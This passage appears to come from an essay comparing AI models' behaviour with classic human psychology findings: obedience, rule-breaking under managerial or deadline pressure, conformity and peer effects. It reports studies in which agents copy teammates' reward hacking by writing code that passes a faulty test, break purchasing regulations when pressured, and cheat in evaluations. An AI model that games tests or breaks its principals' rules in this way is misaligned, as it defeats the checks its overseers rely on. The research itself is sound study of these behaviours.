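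In one of their variations, the researchers deleted the model's comments after each turn, so the record it saw next contained only the words for pressing or refusing. This has no human counterpart, because a man who had protested in Milgram's laboratory could still remember why. Software often trims records like this to save money. With the comments deleted, the number of runs that reached the last button rose from 65 to 105, and for DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 0 to 18 out of 30. Threatening to shut the model down if it kept refusing made little difference, with 61 runs reaching the end.

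The count also depends on what qualifies as a refusal. Models often refused in the wrong format, and the software discarded those answers and asked again. Sometimes the model then obeyed. Milgram's figure has a similar weakness. *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* points out that he judged obedience mainly by whether people gave the shocks, rather than whether they followed the rest of the procedure.

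Findings about personality and obedience in people did not predict how GPT-4o behaved in a version of Milgram's experiment. In 2015, Laurent Bègue and colleagues reported that agreeable and conscientious people had given stronger shocks when the experiment was staged as a French television game show. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) tested GPT-4o with prompts that gave it different personalities. Without a personality prompt, it stopped at level 29 on average, but the most agreeable version stopped between levels 5 and 6. Conscientiousness made almost no difference. Perhaps agreeable people find it hard to disappoint the person in charge, while a model told to be agreeable sides with the person getting the shocks.

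### Deference to managers and users

Office tasks are closer to the work that models do than operating a shock machine is. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. An environmental regulation applied to purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the necessary certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800. When told that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, with no mention of a fine, ten of the models always obeyed it.

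The researchers then tried pressures that work on people. In an Israeli study from 2000, more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a small fine for lateness, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Mentioning a small fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. When the prompt merely stated that the regulation existed, the fine lowered compliance in half of the models. Okamoto and colleagues see the same effect as in the day-care centres, but their prompt also told the models that an audit was unlikely. Some models may have responded to the weak enforcement and not to the fine as a price, so the result is at best a partial match with the human pattern.

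Models also deferred to their superiors. When a manager permitted them to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. An order from the board to cut costs reduced compliance even more. The effect is in the same direction as in humans, though its size is hard to compare.

An urgent deadline was the most effective tactic for users. With weak enforcement and no special instructions, it reduced every model's compliance with the regulation to 9% or less. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson found that only 10% of theology students in a great hurry stopped to help a man slumped in a doorway, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Bluntly overruling the regulation worked less well on the models, and GPT-OSS-120B still obeyed it 67% of the time. People in the later obedience experiments likewise stopped obeying soonest when told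 they had no choice. Human behaviour correctly predicted both results, although the second holds more clearly for some models than for others.

Rank alone has a smaller effect. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave six models roles such as principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. The models complied with an unsafe request 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more often when it came from the higher-ranking character. In GPT-4.1, for example, the rate rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. Higher-ranking characters were also somewhat more persuasive, and in four of the models they said "we" more and "I" less, as leaders of human groups do. The effects mostly ran in the same direction as in humans, but those on compliance were slight.

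### Peer influence

People often break rules after seeing others do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, predicted the same of AI agents and recorded the predictions before running each of 17 experiments. The agents had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents could honestly fail the faulty test, report it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

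Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. For comparison, Scott Carrell, Frederick Malmstrom and James West estimated in 2008, from surveys at three American military academies, that each additional cheater led roughly 0.6 to 0.75 other students to cheat. The prediction was partly right. The agents moved in the predicted direction but responded more uniformly than students do, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

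Approval mattered, as research on social norms would suggest. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. That is still high, but besides permission, the cheat gave agents working code for a test that honest work could not pass. A student who copies a classmate's answers also gets both permission and usable answers.

Objections from peers also influenced agents, as human behaviour would predict. Most of Milgram's participants defied the experimenter once two others had refused. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one teammate had cheated and nobody objected, compared with 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. However, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

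Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for the others. The difference was much smaller when a fresh agent had only the first agent's notes, at 39% compared with 32%. In the overwork experiment, notes did carry an attitude forward. Notes may be better at passing on a mood than permission to break a rule, but the two experiments used different models and tasks.

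In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave three models a text version of Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, in which several people confidently give a wrong answer about the length of a line before the subject speaks. People go along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time. The models almost never did, so the human pattern did not predict their behaviour. The difference from Vaid's result makes sense if models' willingness to follow others depends on what they gain by it. Copying the cheating teammate gives a model a way to pass, while agreeing with Asch's crowd gives it only a wrong answer to an easy question.

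When Bose told the models that they were in a replication of Asch's experiment, one of them, gpt-oss-120B, went along with the group 83% of the time. It gave the correct line and then said it would follow the group. The other two models' behaviour did not change. A model that recognises a famous experiment may therefore act out the textbook result, which could also explain some of the apparent matches with human behaviour in Milgram's experiment. Bose has not yet tested whether a model does this when it has to recognise the experiment without being told.

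### Models playing against copies of themselves

Identical twins cooperate more than fraternal twins in a prisoner's dilemma, so one might expect a model to cooperate with its own copies. In 2025, Olivia Long and Carter Teplica had models play a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. They told some models that they were playing against another AI and others that they were playing against themselves. Models told they were playing against themselves contributed more under some instructions and less under others. The twin findings would lead one to expect only an increase, so the prediction was partly right.

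Twins are also good at coordinating without discussion. Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 was poor at a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. People often take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even when its partner alternated. Two copies that both did this would never meet. GPT-4 did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing. The prediction that copies will coordinate as twins do fails here, although the identical twins in Singapore had much the same problem when they quarrelled over which end of the apparatus to use.

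Language models also choose their words partly at random, so copies with the same instructions can act differently. In the first round of one experiment by Vaid's team, 33% of the copies of a single model cheated. If that rate had been the same for every problem, two copies would have made the same choice only 56% of the time (0.33² + 0.67²). Two fresh copies of an em with identical inputs should match far more often than that, unless the simulation has randomness of its own.

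Copies of a model can behave even more differently when they are given different roles. Vaid used the same model as a reviewer and as a worker. As a reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers cheated after seeing the cheat, which was nearly always marked as rejected. People's judgments can also differ from what people do. The psychiatrists who read about Milgram's procedure expected almost everybody to refuse. Ben-Zion's models showed a similar difference when they condemned the shocks they had given.

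Copies of a model behave less like people when they have no task. Twins and old friends usually stop talking when they run out of things to say, but Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite research in which two instances of the same model, left to talk freely, reliably fell into repetitive loops. The loops differed from model to model. Two copies of Claude, for example, drifted into talk of silence, stillness and eternity.

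### Models as stand-ins for human subjects

Some researchers want to use models in place of human subjects, which would be cheap and would allow experiments that nobody could run on people. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a Llama model on more than 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the story around a task changed.

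Centaur predicts ordinary choices well in familiar kinds of experiment, but critics answered that good predictions do not make it a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat 256 digits from memory, while people manage about seven, so it is a poor guide to human limits. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced a task's instructions with an order to pick one particular option, and Centaur often still gave the answers people had given to the original task. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur complete whole experiments by itself, its behaviour differed from people's, even though it could predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones.

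In Bose's other tests, a model without such training resembled humans more closely on some tasks than on others. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B on the textbook version of each task, except for the invented quantities. An anchoring score of 0 means the model ignored an irrelevant number in the question, and 1 means its estimate moved all the way with that number.

| Human tendency | People | Model, experiment not named | Model, experiment named | Score when not named |
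|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a sure option when it is described as a gain and not as a loss | 50 points | 2 points | 62 points | Miss |
| Continuing a bad project because of money already spent | 35 points | 0 | 0 | Miss |
| Anchoring on an irrelevant number, known facts | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | Miss |
| Anchoring on an irrelevant number, invented quantities | 0.49 | 0.95 | 1.01 | Partial hit |

It is doubtful whether the anchoring in the last row is a bias, because the model had only the number in the question to go on. The model lacked the human middle ground, where people partly know the answer and partly follow the anchor. In a further test, Bose asked the model to divide points between members of its own group and another. With no personality assigned, it refused 10% to 24% of the time, so any favouritism could be measured only in the filtered sample of answers it gave. Bose argues against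 combining such results into one score for how human a model is, because the effects appear and disappear for different reasons.

Simulated subjects also tend to be too similar to one another. James Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT, answering as American survey respondents, came close to their average feelings towards social groups, but its answers varied much less. Bose found the same problem when testing for the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. The model gave modest estimates, as a person might, but nearly all its simulated peers were repeated samples of itself and agreed with it, so it underestimated how many shared its preference by 4 to 18 points. The human effect reversed because of the makeup of the sample, not because of how the model reasoned about other people.

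Too little variation is especially damaging to forecasts about ems, because firms would copy unusual people. In the earlier example, men worked an average of 45 hours a week, and about one in 44 worked more than 65. If a simulated sample had the same average but a standard deviation of 5 hours instead of 10, only about one in 32,000 would work that much. A forecaster who relied on that sample would conclude that the workers an em firm most wanted were extremely rare.

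### Differences between models

Models trained on much the same human writing can behave very differently. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which models cheated across 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. At the high end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, so no single finding about how often people cheat could have predicted all four rates.

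A wide range of behaviour across models is consistent with human patterns, since people vary widely too. In 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues reported handing in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 40 countries. The share that people tried to return ranged from under a quarter in some countries to over 70% in others. Human groups differ in their institutions and upbringing, much as models differ in what their developers reward. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns the reward whether or not they have done the work. Models may learn both honest work and cheating from human writing, but later training affects which they do.

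Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that works all day. If it meets 100 chances to cheat and takes each with a probability of 0.8%, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once (1 − 0.992^100). The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

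The ranking of models also changes with the test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Models from the same developer can differ too. With one accepted cheat on the record, 96% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated, compared with 58% of those running gpt-5.6-terra.

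Okamoto and colleagues found that overall compliance with the purchasing rule ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across their 12 models. Neither scores on standard benchmarks nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance rate. A company choosing a purchasing assistant would have learned more by giving each candidate a few dozen trial orders.
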